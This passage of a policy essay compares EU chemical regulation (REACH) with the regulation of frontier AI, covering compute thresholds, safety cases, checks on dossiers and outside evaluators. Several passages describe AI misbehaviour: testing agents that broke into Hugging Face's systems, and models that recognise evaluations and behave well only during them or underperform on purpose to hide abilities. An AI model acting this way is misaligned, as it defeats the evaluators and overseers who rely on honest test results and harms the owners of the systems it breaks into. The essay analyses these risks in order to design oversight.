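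A developer can also make a model more capable without much training. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites research on four ways to get frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or spend more compute each time the model answers a question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation. Narrow models are another gap, because a model trained mostly on biological data could be dangerous in that field despite poor general scores (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

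Even capability is an incomplete guide to danger. *PropensityBench* compared users' ratings of models' general quality with how safely the models behaved when they had access to dangerous tools. The correlation was only about 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Capability still matters, because a model that would try to build a weapon but can't does little harm. But two models with the same compute and ability may need different safeguards.

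Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some support them if they are well designed, others reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* takes the third position. It also explains that compute remains attractive because developers can estimate it before they build a model, and the companies that run data centres may be able to verify it.

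These advantages matter most in deciding who must register. If a law required registration only for models that had failed a capability test, it would need another rule to decide who must take the test. A compute threshold can serve as that rule reasonably well, even if compute is a poor measure of danger, provided that the first duties are light. Heavier duties should depend on test results.

An AI law could also follow Annex III by requiring fuller testing below the compute threshold when there are signs of danger, such as training on hazardous biological data or distillation from a frontier model. The number of users could be another sign. The European Commission's research centre has studied a model's reach as a criterion, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026)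 objects that existing thresholds set developers' duties as capability rises but do little to specify who may obtain that capability.

Whatever the threshold, someone should have to review it. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this.

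### When a changed model needs a new registration

A company must update its REACH registration if it learns of a new hazard, adds a use or moves up a tonnage band, but the substance itself stays the same. An AI developer may change its model every few weeks, and other companies may change it further.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the EU treats the original developer's updates as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute they use. The developer therefore cannot escape its duties by calling an update minor, but even a major update does not count as a new model. Another company that modifies the model is responsible only for its modification, and only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

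That threshold is very high. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the compute used in the original training. For a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the EU rule applies to modifications above 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while typical fine-tuning would take less than 6 × 10^23. A company could remove a model's safeguards with far less compute than would trigger the rule. The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a developer's duties.

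California's act counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the 10^26 threshold. It also requires a new public report when the developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a model. Large developers decide for themselves when a modification is substantial and must publish how they decide. Publication lets outsiders criticise the criteria, but a developer in a hurry has a reason to interpret them in its own favour.

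Tools such as a web browser or a bank account are harder still, because they can make a model more dangerous without any further training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law.

Under REACH, a supplier's safety report describes the conditions under which a use is safe. Under Article 37, an industrial customer that wants to use the substance outside those conditions can ask the supplier to assess the new use, or must generally prepare its own safety report. An AI developer could likewise state which tools, level of autonomy and kinds of fine-tuning its tests covered. A customer that went beyond them would have to test the new arrangement or ask the developer to. Small changes within the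 tested conditions would need nothing further, which would keep the burden on most companies low.

### What could replace a no-effect level

A no-effect level works because harm usually rises with dose, and many substances do no harm below a certain dose. AI has no obvious equivalent. Ten harmless answers don't show that the eleventh will be harmless, and an attacker will keep searching for a question that produces a harmful answer.

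If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all fail, they can be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. If the public then made a million similar attempts, up to 10,000 could still succeed. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million failed attempts. Even this would hold only if attackers tried the same things as testers, and in practice attackers learn from each failure.

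A developer could instead provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the developer might claim that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. If tests show that it can, the developer must argue something else, perhaps that safeguards block nearly all such requests and that the developer would detect and stop the rest in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can look for the weakest one. A safety case can also cover several layers of protection, which are hard to capture in a single number.

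But the evidence may conflict. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that models' scores on a virology test rose from about 30% in 2024 to about 52% in 2026, but that the 2026 model gave only "modest" measured help with biological work. It concludes that no single evaluation can serve as the threshold for biological risk. Models provide a lot of information and some help with design, but their help in completing the whole process is low and uncertain. A developer who emphasised the practical result and a critic who emphasised the test score would both be describing the same model fairly.

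Safety cases also lack default assumptions. A chemical company that knows nothing about how people differ from rats must still divide by the standard factors, so ignorance makes its limit stricter. But a safety case may omit a danger that the developer hasn't thought of. The developer writes the case and profits if the regulator accepts it.

A law could reduce these problems by fixing some of each case's content in advance. It could list the threats that every case must address and require developers to say what finding would overturn their conclusion. It could also require a margin, for example by making developers assume that attackers will get more out of a model than the testers did. Nobody knows how large this margin should be. Chemists' safety factors have the same weakness to some extent, but they draw on decades of comparisons between species.

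### Polymers and research

REACH exempts polymers from registration because they are numerous and often less hazardous than their monomers, which companies must generally still register. The exemption was meant to last until there was a practical way to identify the polymers that needed registration.

AI laws make a similar choice when they regulate the underlying model but not most applications built on it, which greatly reduces the number of registrations. However, connecting a model to tools usually makes it more capable, whereas linking monomers into a polymer usually makes them less reactive. Data on the model alone are therefore less reassuring than data on monomers, which is another reason to require developers to state the conditions they have tested.

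REACH also exempts substances used in product and process research from registration for five years, and ECHA can extend the period. This exemption, in Article 9, has no tonnage limit, but the company must tell ECHA what the substance is, how hazardous it is, how much it expects to use and which customers will handle it. ECHA can require that only trained staff handle the substance, under controlled conditions, that the public never receives it, and that the company collects what is left over.

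The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, by leaving models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release out of its definition of a general-purpose model. The duty to notify the European Commission about the most capable models can still begin during development. California has no general research exemption, but its public reports are due only at release, and giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as release. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

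A broad research exemption would be a mistake for frontier AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour in August.

A rule that applied only from release would have come too late for this. California's duty to report incidents would probably not reliably cover such a case either. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously hurt, or of over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

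New York's law applies at an earlier stage. From 2027, a large developer may not develop a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The act requires the statement to include only the developer's identity, addresses, owners and contact people, although the regulator can ask for more. REACH's research notice is more useful, because ECHA learns from it what the hazard is and who will be near it.

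An AI version could require developers to notify the regulator before a training run above the threshold, describing the model's expected capabilities, the tools and internet access planned for testing, and how they would stop the model. The regulator could then set conditions on containment, as ECHA can. Most academic research would be unaffected, since few universities can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities. Any further exemption would mainly benefit the companies whose experiments are the most hazardous.

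## Checking what companies submit

Companies sent ECHA 13,978 registration dossiers in 2025, including updates. ECHA refused 151, according to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A company can sell its substance once its dossier gets past this first check, and most dossiers never get a closer look.

### Four kinds of check

The first check is for completeness, and software does most of it. The software looks for missing items, such as a study summary or a reason for skipping a test. ECHA staff checked 31% of the 2025 dossiers by hand. If something is missing, ECHA asks the company for an update, which it did 639 times that year. It refuses the registration if the company still doesn't provide the data or pay the fee. But Article 20 of REACH excludes any assessment of quality at this stage, so a badly designed study can pass if its summary is in the right place.

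A compliance check examines the content of a company's dossier. According to ECHA's *What is Compliance Check?*, a full check covers everything in the dossier that safe use depends on, while a targeted check may cover only one or a few test results. If the dossier falls short, ECHA drafts a decision ordering the missing data and later examines the company's reply.

ECHA also examines companies' proposals for new tests, including 108 in 2025 (CIRS, *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*, 2026). Delay matters because the substance stays on sale in the meantime. ECHA's *Annual Report 2024* acknowledges that the agency missed some legal deadlines for examining proposals that year because it prioritized a backlog of other cases.

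The last kind of check is substance evaluation by member states, which can find a risk even when the dossier contains everything the law requires. Member states finished 14 of these evaluations in 2025 and recommended considering further controls for 12 of the substances. They choose substances they already have some reason to worry about, so a high proportion is to be expected. ECHA also issues few decisions ordering data under this procedure, with three in 2024 and 12 in 2025.

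### What happens to a bad dossier

ECHA has the most power at the start, when it can keep a substance off the market by refusing an incomplete registration. After that, it can order companies to provide data, but it can't withdraw a registration for poor data. Ten years after evaluation began, ECHA confirmed that it had no legal mandate to revoke market access based on a compliance check.

ECHA issued 206 decisions cancelling registrations in 2025. The reasons it mentions include companies that no longer exist, EU sanctions, and companies that stop making a substance when they receive a draft decision. Cancellations for these reasons are not penalties for weak evidence.

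If a company doesn't answer an order properly, ECHA notifies the national authorities, who are responsible for enforcement. Each member state sets its own penalties, so the penalty for ignoring ECHA depends partly on where the company is based.

A company can also reply with an argument instead of a study. *Decisions of the Echa Board of Appeal* (Fasey and Bolzonello, 2020) explains that even after a compliance decision, a company may claim one of the grounds for skipping a standard test, and ECHA then has to assess the argument. This is fair to a company with a good scientific case, but it also lets companies without one delay.

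### How much ECHA has checked

REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. This proved too low, and many dossiers still failed to comply. ECHA explained in an action plan on dossier quality that 5% had seemed enough when combined with national penalties. In 2019 the EU raised the minimum to 20%, and ECHA had reached 21% by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra (2024), a legal news service.

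By the end of 2025 ECHA had checked 16,100 registrations, or 23.5% of the total. This figure overstates the amount of checking, because companies that register a substance jointly rely on the same data, so one check can cover several registrations. In 2025 ECHA carried out only 214 checks, 190 of them full checks, but these covered nearly 1,200 registrations.

An older table, reproduced by BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, seems to use a different counting method. It lists 1,952 checks up to 2017, which it gives as 4.6% of registrations. ECHA did about 300 checks in each of 2023 and 2024, a pace too slow to reach 23.5% by 2025 if each check still counted as one registration. The newer method is reasonable for shared hazard data but less so for what each company reports separately, such as its own uses.

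The number of substances checked is even less clear. Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) gives 3,200 by the end of 2024, but CIRS gives 2,380 by the end of 2025. A running total can't fall while checks continue, so the two editions of the statistics must count different things. The later edition emphasises substances registered before 2019 at over 100 tonnes a year, and it separates full checks from targeted ones. Its lower figure therefore probably leaves out substances registered at lower tonnages, or those that had only a targeted check. The yearly figures also depend on which checks are counted. In 2025, 179 substances had a full check and 196 had a check of some kind.

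ECHA sent out 208 final decisions after compliance checks in 2025. It also finished examining companies' replies for 241 substances. In about 70% of cases the company had supplied the data, and ECHA referred the other 30% to member states for enforcement.

These last figures may be unreliable, because Bergeson & Campbell report the same 241 and 70% for 2024. ECHA's annual reports give 219 substances for 2024 and 180 compliance-check decisions for 2025. One year's results may have been copied into the next, so the 70% is best treated as a rough rate. It still suggests that companies often fail to supply the data on time, even under a legally binding order.

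Capacity was part of the problem. ECHA missed several of its evaluation targets in 2025, which it blamed on team changes and IT trouble. ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), a summary of ECHA's review of 2021 to 2025, lists data quality, committee workload and coordinating enforcement as significant challenges.

### Targeted and random checks

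Between 2008 and 2010, ECHA checked 105 dossiers, some picked at random, and adopted 12 decisions. By the end of 2013, it had found 69% of the dossiers it evaluated non-compliant, Chemical Industry Journal reported. In 2016, 168 of 183 new checks led to a request for more data, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017).

ECHA was gaining experience and getting better at choosing which dossiers to check, which would raise the failure rate among those it checked even if dossiers overall were not getting worse. Nearly all of the 13 dossiers it checked in 2025 from companies that had left a joint registration were deficient, which is unsurprising because ECHA had singled them out.

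Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 files, 300 of them deficient, and has time to check 100. Its software flags 200 files as suspicious, and 150 of these are deficient. The table compares the average results of three ways to use the 100 checks. All the numbers are invented.

| Files checked | Deficient files found | What the regulator learns about all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 30 | About 30% are deficient, give or take 9 percentage points |
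| 100 flagged files | 75 | Very little, because 75% is the rate among suspicious files only |
| 80 flagged files and 20 at random | 66 | About 30% are deficient, give or take 20 percentage points |

Targeting finds two and a half times as many deficient files as random selection does. But it never checks the 800 files that the software did not flag, which include 150 of the 300 deficient ones. Companies may also learn what triggers a flag and avoid it. The mixed plan finds nine fewer deficient files than targeting, but it keeps every company at some risk of a check and gives a rough estimate of the overall deficiency rate. It seems the best of the three plans for most regulators, and its estimate becomes more precise as results from the random checks build up over several years.

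### What the German reviews found

The best evidence on dossiers in general comes from a bulk review by BfR and Umweltbundesamt, the German environment agency. ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015) reports that, in the first part of the project, reviewers spent five months manually checking 1,932 dossiers from the 2010 registration deadline against seven important requirements. They rated each one compliant, non-compliant or "complex", meaning that the screening could not determine whether it complied.

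The published results cover 1,814 dossiers. Umweltbundesamt reported that 58% failed at least one of the seven requirements and 27% failed two or more. *REACH Compliance*, published by the German environment ministry (BMUV), reports that only one dossier met all seven. The other 42% were inconclusive, often because the company had used data from a similar substance or argued that it could skip a test. Common reasons for failure included tests on material that did not match the registered substance and studies that did not follow the appropriate guidelines.

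In a later part of the review, reviewers looked more closely at waivers and other departures from the standard tests. On average across the types of data, 45% of entries were compliant, 24% were non-compliant and 31% were still unresolved (Umweltbundesamt, 2020). The non-compliant share ranged from 9% to 46%. According to CIRS, the low figure was for toxicity to reproduction and the high one for harm to wildlife.

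The 58% and 24% figures measure different things, so the fall between them does not mean that dossiers improved. The first is the share of dossiers with at least one failure, and the second is the average share of failures for a single type of data. A modest failure rate per entry can leave most dossiers with at least one failure. If every dossier had seven entries, each with an independent 12% chance of failing, about 59% of dossiers would have at least one. Real failures tend to cluster in the same dossiers, so this calculation is only a guide.

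The project covered more than 3,800 dossiers for substances made or imported at 100 tonnes a year or more (BfR). It gives a better picture of these dossiers than ECHA's targeted checks can. Its results can't be extended to substances made or imported in the smallest quantities, because their dossiers have to meet fewer data requirements and so have fewer ways to fail.

National inspectors also look for companies that have not registered at all. According to EU Transition Pathways, a European Commission site, they carried out 2,603 targeted checks on imports in a recent EU-wide project, covering registration, restrictions and authorisation. 3E's *Concerning REACH Violations* (2026) reports a surge in violations in 2024, in goods ranging from industrial mixtures to jewellery and toys. Inspectors chose what to check, so the results don't represent all imports, and the surge may partly reflect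 better targeting. The project recommended that importers learn their duties before importing and obtain evidence of compliance, such as laboratory reports.

### Why a poor file needs a cost

Imagine a company that has to decide whether to pay for a required study costing S. There is a probability q that the regulator checks its file, finds the gap and orders the study, with a penalty F on top. If the company skips the study, its expected cost is q(S + F). Skipping is therefore cheaper unless

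F > S(1 − q) / q

If a study costs €100,000 and the chance of a check is 5%, the penalty would have to be above €1.9 million for waiting to cost the company more, on average, than buying the study now. At 20%, it would have to be above €400,000. If the regulator checks every file, any penalty is enough. But with no penalty, the company never loses by waiting, even if a check is certain, because at worst it has to buy the study later.

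Compliance decisions under REACH are close to this last case. ECHA can order the study but can't fine the company, and the company usually risks a national penalty only after it has failed to obey. Raising the minimum from 5% to 20% therefore helped less than it could have. When the burden of proof moves to companies, authorities receive paperwork whose quality depends on whether anyone reads it and what happens if it is bad.

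The formula's assumption that companies care only about money is too cynical. Under a voluntary plan run by Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, companies have re-evaluated 5,833 dossiers since 2019 as lead or individual registrants, without an order for each one. Warmington (2025), in *CEFIC has issued its sixth progress report*, reports that about 73% of re-evaluated dossiers needed an update for 2024. Some updates probably went beyond what the law requires, but the high share suggests that many companies had been relying on dossiers they would not have defended if asked.

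### Checking an AI developer's tests

An AI regulator would have far fewer files to check than ECHA. Even Epoch AI's highest forecast for 2028 is only 306 models above the EU's compute threshold, compared with ECHA's nearly 14,000 dossiers a year. The regulator could check every file, so it would have little need to choose which companies to target.

But even when a regulator has few files, it may not check them all. Britain has run its own version of REACH since 2021, and by the end of 2025 it had received 116 registrations for novel substances. The regulator had checked 51 of them, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, and 11 of these needed more data. It had checked only three of the 12 substances in the two highest tonnage bands. An AI law should therefore set a deadline for each check and fund the staff needed to meet it.

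Checking AI test results would be harder than checking chemical ones. A toxicologist can compare a rat study with a published guideline and see whether the laboratory used enough animals. A regulator would learn little from a statement that a model failed to help with a biological weapon unless it knew how hard the testers had tried. It would need the questions they asked, the tools they gave the model, the number of attempts, and enough access to repeat some of the tests. It would also need to know which version they tested. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one makes the same mistake as the companies whose test material did not match their substance.

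In both chemicals and AI, the company usually pays for the tests. Chemical laboratories at least follow common quality rules, known as Good Laboratory Practice, and ECHA can ask for an audit of a study. It asked for 12 in 2025, 11 of them random. AI has no equally settled rules. Anka Reuel, a researcher on AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become less reliable when testers move from single models to systems of several agents. Random audits would still be useful, because an auditor can see whether a developer left out bad results even if the best method is in dispute.

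A more serious difficulty is that a model, unlike a solvent, may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, using software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Engineers wrote that software to cheat, but a model might learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial and good behaviour in them earns a reward.

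If a model misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, it will misbehave in only 0.5% of tests. Running ten times as many tests would make that figure more precise but no closer to 5%. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, and the file would then accurately record a misleading result.

Testers can partly address this by copying real tasks closely, retraining the model on the dangerous task to see whether a hidden ability appears, or studying records of the model in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to be sure results hold outside the settings tested. Records of ordinary use address that worry most directly, but outsiders can study them only if the developer gives them access.

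### Auditors and embedded evaluators

In the United States, outside checks on frontier developers were still mostly voluntary in October 2026. Illinois's new law, SB 315, does not require audits until 2028. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but no regulator can enforce the pledge.

Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its own promise. On 15 October it announced that six employees of METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can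 publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

METR may not see customer data or the model's architecture. There are good reasons to protect both, especially customer privacy. But customer data include most of the records of ordinary use, which are the best check on whether a model behaves differently in tests. Records of Anthropic staff using its models might fill part of the gap.

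Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and with its level of access, it needs approval to publish. Anthropic has also named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

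OpenAI has made a similar commitment but was still finalising contracts in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on staff who will talk to them, and a law could protect those conversations.

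Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right that METR can't audit everything Anthropic does, but it could still check a few important claims thoroughly. If it chose some of them at random, Anthropic would not know in advance which ones.

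The main weakness of these arrangements is that the developer chooses the evaluator and can end the relationship. A regulator could instead appoint evaluators from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers, and decide what they may publish. It would also need the power, which ECHA lacks, to suspend a model's release or wider deployment when its file is deficient. With so few files, the regulator could check each one before release, and a developer that had skimped on its tests would lose weeks of sales.

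## Deciding which hazards trigger heavier duties

A complete and honest dossier may show that a substance causes cancer. Under REACH, the company can keep selling it, but authorities can use the finding to identify it as a substance of very high concern (SVHC). This brings some duties at once and can later lead to a ban on every use that lacks permission.

A law on frontier AI needs a similar step between registering a model and restricting it. Lawmakers have to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to trigger heavier duties, how much evidence is needed to find that a model has one, and who makes that finding. So far, it has mostly been the developer.

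### The hazards in Article 57

Article 57 of REACH names five kinds of hazard and leaves a sixth category open.

| Point | Hazard | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Cancer | Meets the criteria for category 1A or 1B |
| (b) | Mutations that can be inherited | The same |
| (c) | Harm to fertility or the unborn | The same |
| (d) | Persistent, builds up in living things, and toxic | Meets set criteria for all three |
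| (e) | Very persistent and builds up very strongly | Meets stricter criteria for both, with no proof of toxicity |
| (f) | Anything of "equivalent level of concern", such as hormone disruption | Scientific evidence of probable serious effects, judged case by case |

The categories in the first three rows come from the EU's system for classifying hazards. Category 1A covers hazards known mostly from human evidence, and 1B covers hazards presumed mostly from animal evidence. A suspected carcinogen goes into category 2, which Article 57(a) does not cover.

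Article 57(e) of REACH, which covers very persistent and very bioaccumulative substances, is unusual because it requires no evidence of harm. If such a substance later turned out to be toxic, nobody could remove it from the environment. The nearest AI equivalent would be a trigger based on irreversibility, such as a plan to publish a capable model's weights, or a test showing that a model can copy itself to other computers and keep running there. A regulator could apply such a trigger without proving that the model can help build a weapon.

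Member states propose most listings. A proposal that draws comments needs unanimous agreement, but abstentions don't block it, which makes agreement easier to reach. One listing of bisphenol A, a chemical used to make plastics, went through even though four governments abstained.

Listing depends on hazard rather than risk, so one finding holds for every use. Authorities can make that finding without the exposure data that companies hold. The drawback is that listing also covers substances whose main use involves little exposure. Bisphenol A is used mostly as an intermediate, which factories turn into another substance, and REACH exempts intermediates from authorisation. PlasticsEurope, the plastics producers' association, argued that intermediates should be exempt from listing too. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in *PlasticsEurope v ECHA* (2023), because listing depends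 on a substance's intrinsic properties and not on its use.

Judging a substance by its hazard can lead to a very different conclusion from judging it by its risk. CHEM Trust, which campaigns against harmful chemicals, reports in *How long will substances of very high concern still be allowed* (2026) that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) confirmed that companies may legally use 23 substances of very high concern in plastics that touch food. EFSA thought only one of the 23 approvals, for melamine, needed a review. A very hazardous substance can still pose a low risk if very little of it reaches the food.

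### Bisphenol A and the open category

ECHA first listed bisphenol A in January 2017 because it harms reproduction. France then proposed also listing it for disrupting human hormones, and Germany for disrupting the hormones of wildlife. Each proposal succeeded in about four months. Extra grounds for listing change little at first, but they matter if the substance later needs authorisation, because an applicant has to address only the hazards for which it was put on the authorisation list.

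Neither new ground fitted points (a) to (e), so both relied on point (f). The authorities first had to show that bisphenol A is a hormone disruptor. For wildlife, they found that it imitates oestrogen in some fish and blocks thyroid hormones in some amphibians. They then had to show that this raised a level of concern equivalent to that of the named hazards.

PlasticsEurope pointed out that bisphenol A breaks down quickly and hardly accumulates, unlike the substances in points (d) and (e). ECHA relied on other similarities, namely that bisphenol A's effects were severe and irreversible and that a safe level was hard to establish, partly because some effects appear only if exposure happens at a certain stage of life. The judges accepted this reasoning, so a substance can be of equivalent concern without sharing the properties of the substances already named.

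An AI law would benefit from a category like this, because any list of dangerous abilities will probably miss some. The law could name help with biological weapons and hacking, for example, and let the regulator add other abilities that could cause harm as severe and as hard to reverse. It would need criteria for these additions so that developers can tell what might count. Severity, irreversibility and the lack of a known safe level would be a reasonable start.

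### What the courts required as proof

PlasticsEurope challenged all three listings and lost each time, according to ClientEarth (2023), an environmental law group that supported ECHA in court. PlasticsEurope appealed the rulings on the two hormone-related listings and lost again. The last judgment came in March 2023, more than five years after the listing it concerned.

The courts gave ECHA broad discretion over complex science and reviewed its finding that bisphenol A disrupts hormones only for manifest error. To win, PlasticsEurope had to show that ECHA had completely and wrongly ignored a reliable study, and that including the study would have made the finding implausible.

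The Court of Justice also allowed ECHA to use weaker studies, as long as it gave them less weight. ECHA had based its main findings on the more reliable studies and used the others as support. PlasticsEurope objected that this let ECHA pick the evidence that suited it. The Court replied that ECHA had sorted the studies by reliability and relevance, not by whether they supported its conclusion. That answer is fair in principle, but an agency convinced of a hazard may well judge studies that confirm it more leniently.

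PlasticsEurope's best argument concerned EFSA, which had reviewed many of the same studies in 2015. EFSA found it "as likely as not" that bisphenol A had some of the effects in question, and did not conclude that it was a hormone disruptor. The Court of Justice of the European Union saw no contradiction, because EFSA was assessing the risk of a particular use while ECHA was assessing the hazard (*Judgment of the Court (Ninth Chamber)*, 2021). That difference explains why the agencies could reach different conclusions, but not why they should rate the quality of the same study differently.

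Later events favoured the hazard approach. In 2015, EFSA set a tolerable daily intake of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. In 2023, after reviewing newer evidence, it cut this to 0.2 nanograms, which is 20,000 times lower. The 2017 hazard finding needed no revision. If listing had depended on risk, the 2015 figure would have been a strong argument against listing.

The judges also held that ECHA did not have to wait for a large American study then under way. This matters for AI, where a better test is usually expected within months and regulators could keep delaying a decision to wait for it.

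Article 57(f) requires evidence of "probable" serious effects, but the rulings left open whether possible effects are enough. The General Court, the lower EU court, thought they were, but it also found that ECHA had shown probable effects, so the Court of Justice did not need to decide whether the lower court was right. ClientEarth's *Clarifications from the Court of Justice of the EU* treats possible effects as sufficient, which goes further than the appeal judgment, and describes the burden of proving equivalent concern as "not heavy". PlasticsEurope called the 2020 ruling on wildlife legally flawed and based on a misrepresentation of the evidence.

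Under REACH, doubt about whether a substance has the hazard is thus a reason not to list it, but once the evidence for the hazard is good enough, doubt about the safe level is a reason to list it. An AI regulator could apply the same rule. If tests show that a model can find and exploit serious software flaws, the developer should face heavier duties even if nobody knows how many attackers would succeed with it.

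### What listing does at once

Listing a substance serves to improve information for professionals and the public, according to a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on one of the bisphenol A cases. Listing does not ban the substance, and the Court thought its legal effects were proportionate because of this purpose.

Suppliers must inform business customers, and consumers who ask, about listed substances in articles. Turkchem's *ECHA Lists Two More Substances as SVHC* describes the other immediate duties. Companies that sell a listed substance, alone or in mixtures, must update the safety data sheets they give customers. Producers and importers of articles must notify ECHA within six months if those articles together contain more than a tonne of the substance a year.

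The duty to inform is modest because a supplier has to pass on only the information available to it, and the substance's name is enough if safe use requires nothing more. A shop that sells a toy may know nothing about the plastic in it, and few parents will think to ask.

A listing can also trigger duties under other laws. *Inclusion of Over a Hundred Endocrine Disruptors and PBT/vPvB Substances*, in the National Law Review, describes a plan to turn earlier findings on hormone disruptors and persistent substances, including those from the Candidate List, into binding EU classifications, which can then lead to limits on the substances in toys and medical devices. The Commission missed its June 2026 deadline for doing this. According to the article, some companies may have disagreed with the original findings, and newer data may contradict some of them. The public consultation will be the only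 chance to challenge a classification before it becomes binding.

Reusing a finding saves other regulators from repeating the work. Under an AI law, a finding about a model's hacking ability could likewise go to the authorities responsible for banks or hospitals. Findings about models go out of date quickly, so those authorities should also receive each finding's expiry date.

### Which substances go further

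The Candidate List had 253 entries on 4 February 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). Some entries cover a group of chemicals, so the list includes more than 253 substances. ECHA added 44 substances between 2021 and 2025 and recommended 19 for authorisation, according to ChemRadar's summary of the agency's own review. ECHA can recommend a substance many years after listing it, so the 19 are not simply a share of the 44.

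Under Article 58, ECHA gives priority to substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (or very persistent and very bioaccumulative), are widely dispersed in use, or are used in high volumes. ECHA scores each listed substance on hazard, volume and spread of use, and those with the highest totals normally get priority. It excludes exempt uses from the volume, so a chemical made in huge quantities but used almost entirely as an intermediate can score low.

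Exposure first affects how REACH treats an SVHC at this stage. Volume and spread of use are rough measures of exposure, but ECHA already has them from the registration dossiers. ECHA then consults the public, and in February 2026 it gave people three months to comment on four more substances (APA Engineering).

The same order would suit AI. A regulator could first decide whether a model has a dangerous ability, then decide which models need attention soonest based on how many users each has, what tools are connected to it and whether its weights are available. It should not use the number of users to decide whether the hazard exists, because a model with few users can be stolen or published, and its exposure would then change suddenly.

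### Does listing persuade companies to switch?

ClientEarth called the bisphenol A listing a signal to the market to invest in alternatives. This is plausible, because listing brings more paperwork, awkward questions from customers and a possible ban. But ClientEarth was celebrating a court victory, and its statement included no figures on how many companies switched.

Listing a substance gives companies a stronger reason to replace it when authorities are more likely to require permission for its use later. Suppose replacing it costs a company €1 million now, or €3 million in a hurry if permission is later required. Leaving other costs aside, switching now pays only if the company thinks the chance of that requirement is above a third. If few listed substances become subject to the requirement each year, many companies will reasonably wait.

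Companies that do switch may not choose something safer. The obvious replacements for bisphenol A are its chemical relatives. Many makers of till receipts moved to bisphenol S, which ECHA listed in 2023 for similar hazards. A restriction on bisphenol A in receipt paper contributed more to that move than bisphenol A's own listing did. One of the two entries added to the list in February 2026 is another relative, bisphenol AF.

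The Commission is preparing a restriction on hormone-disrupting bisphenols as a group, covering uses such as leather, textiles and PVC products. Haufe's *EU-Kommission aktualisiert Restrictions Roadmap* reports that it had not decided on one as of July 2026. Authorities could have warned companies against using the whole group much earlier.

A finding against one AI model could similarly push customers towards a related model with the same abilities and a different name. A regulator could presume that a finding applies to models derived from the same base model, or to any more capable successor, unless the developer's tests show otherwise.

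Customers may avoid a solvent once it is officially listed as a carcinogen, but an official finding that an AI model is dangerously capable could attract customers, because many want a model that is good at finding software flaws. An AI law therefore cannot count on publicity to reduce exposure, and needs to attach duties to the finding, such as stronger security for the model's weights.

### Who names the hazard in AI

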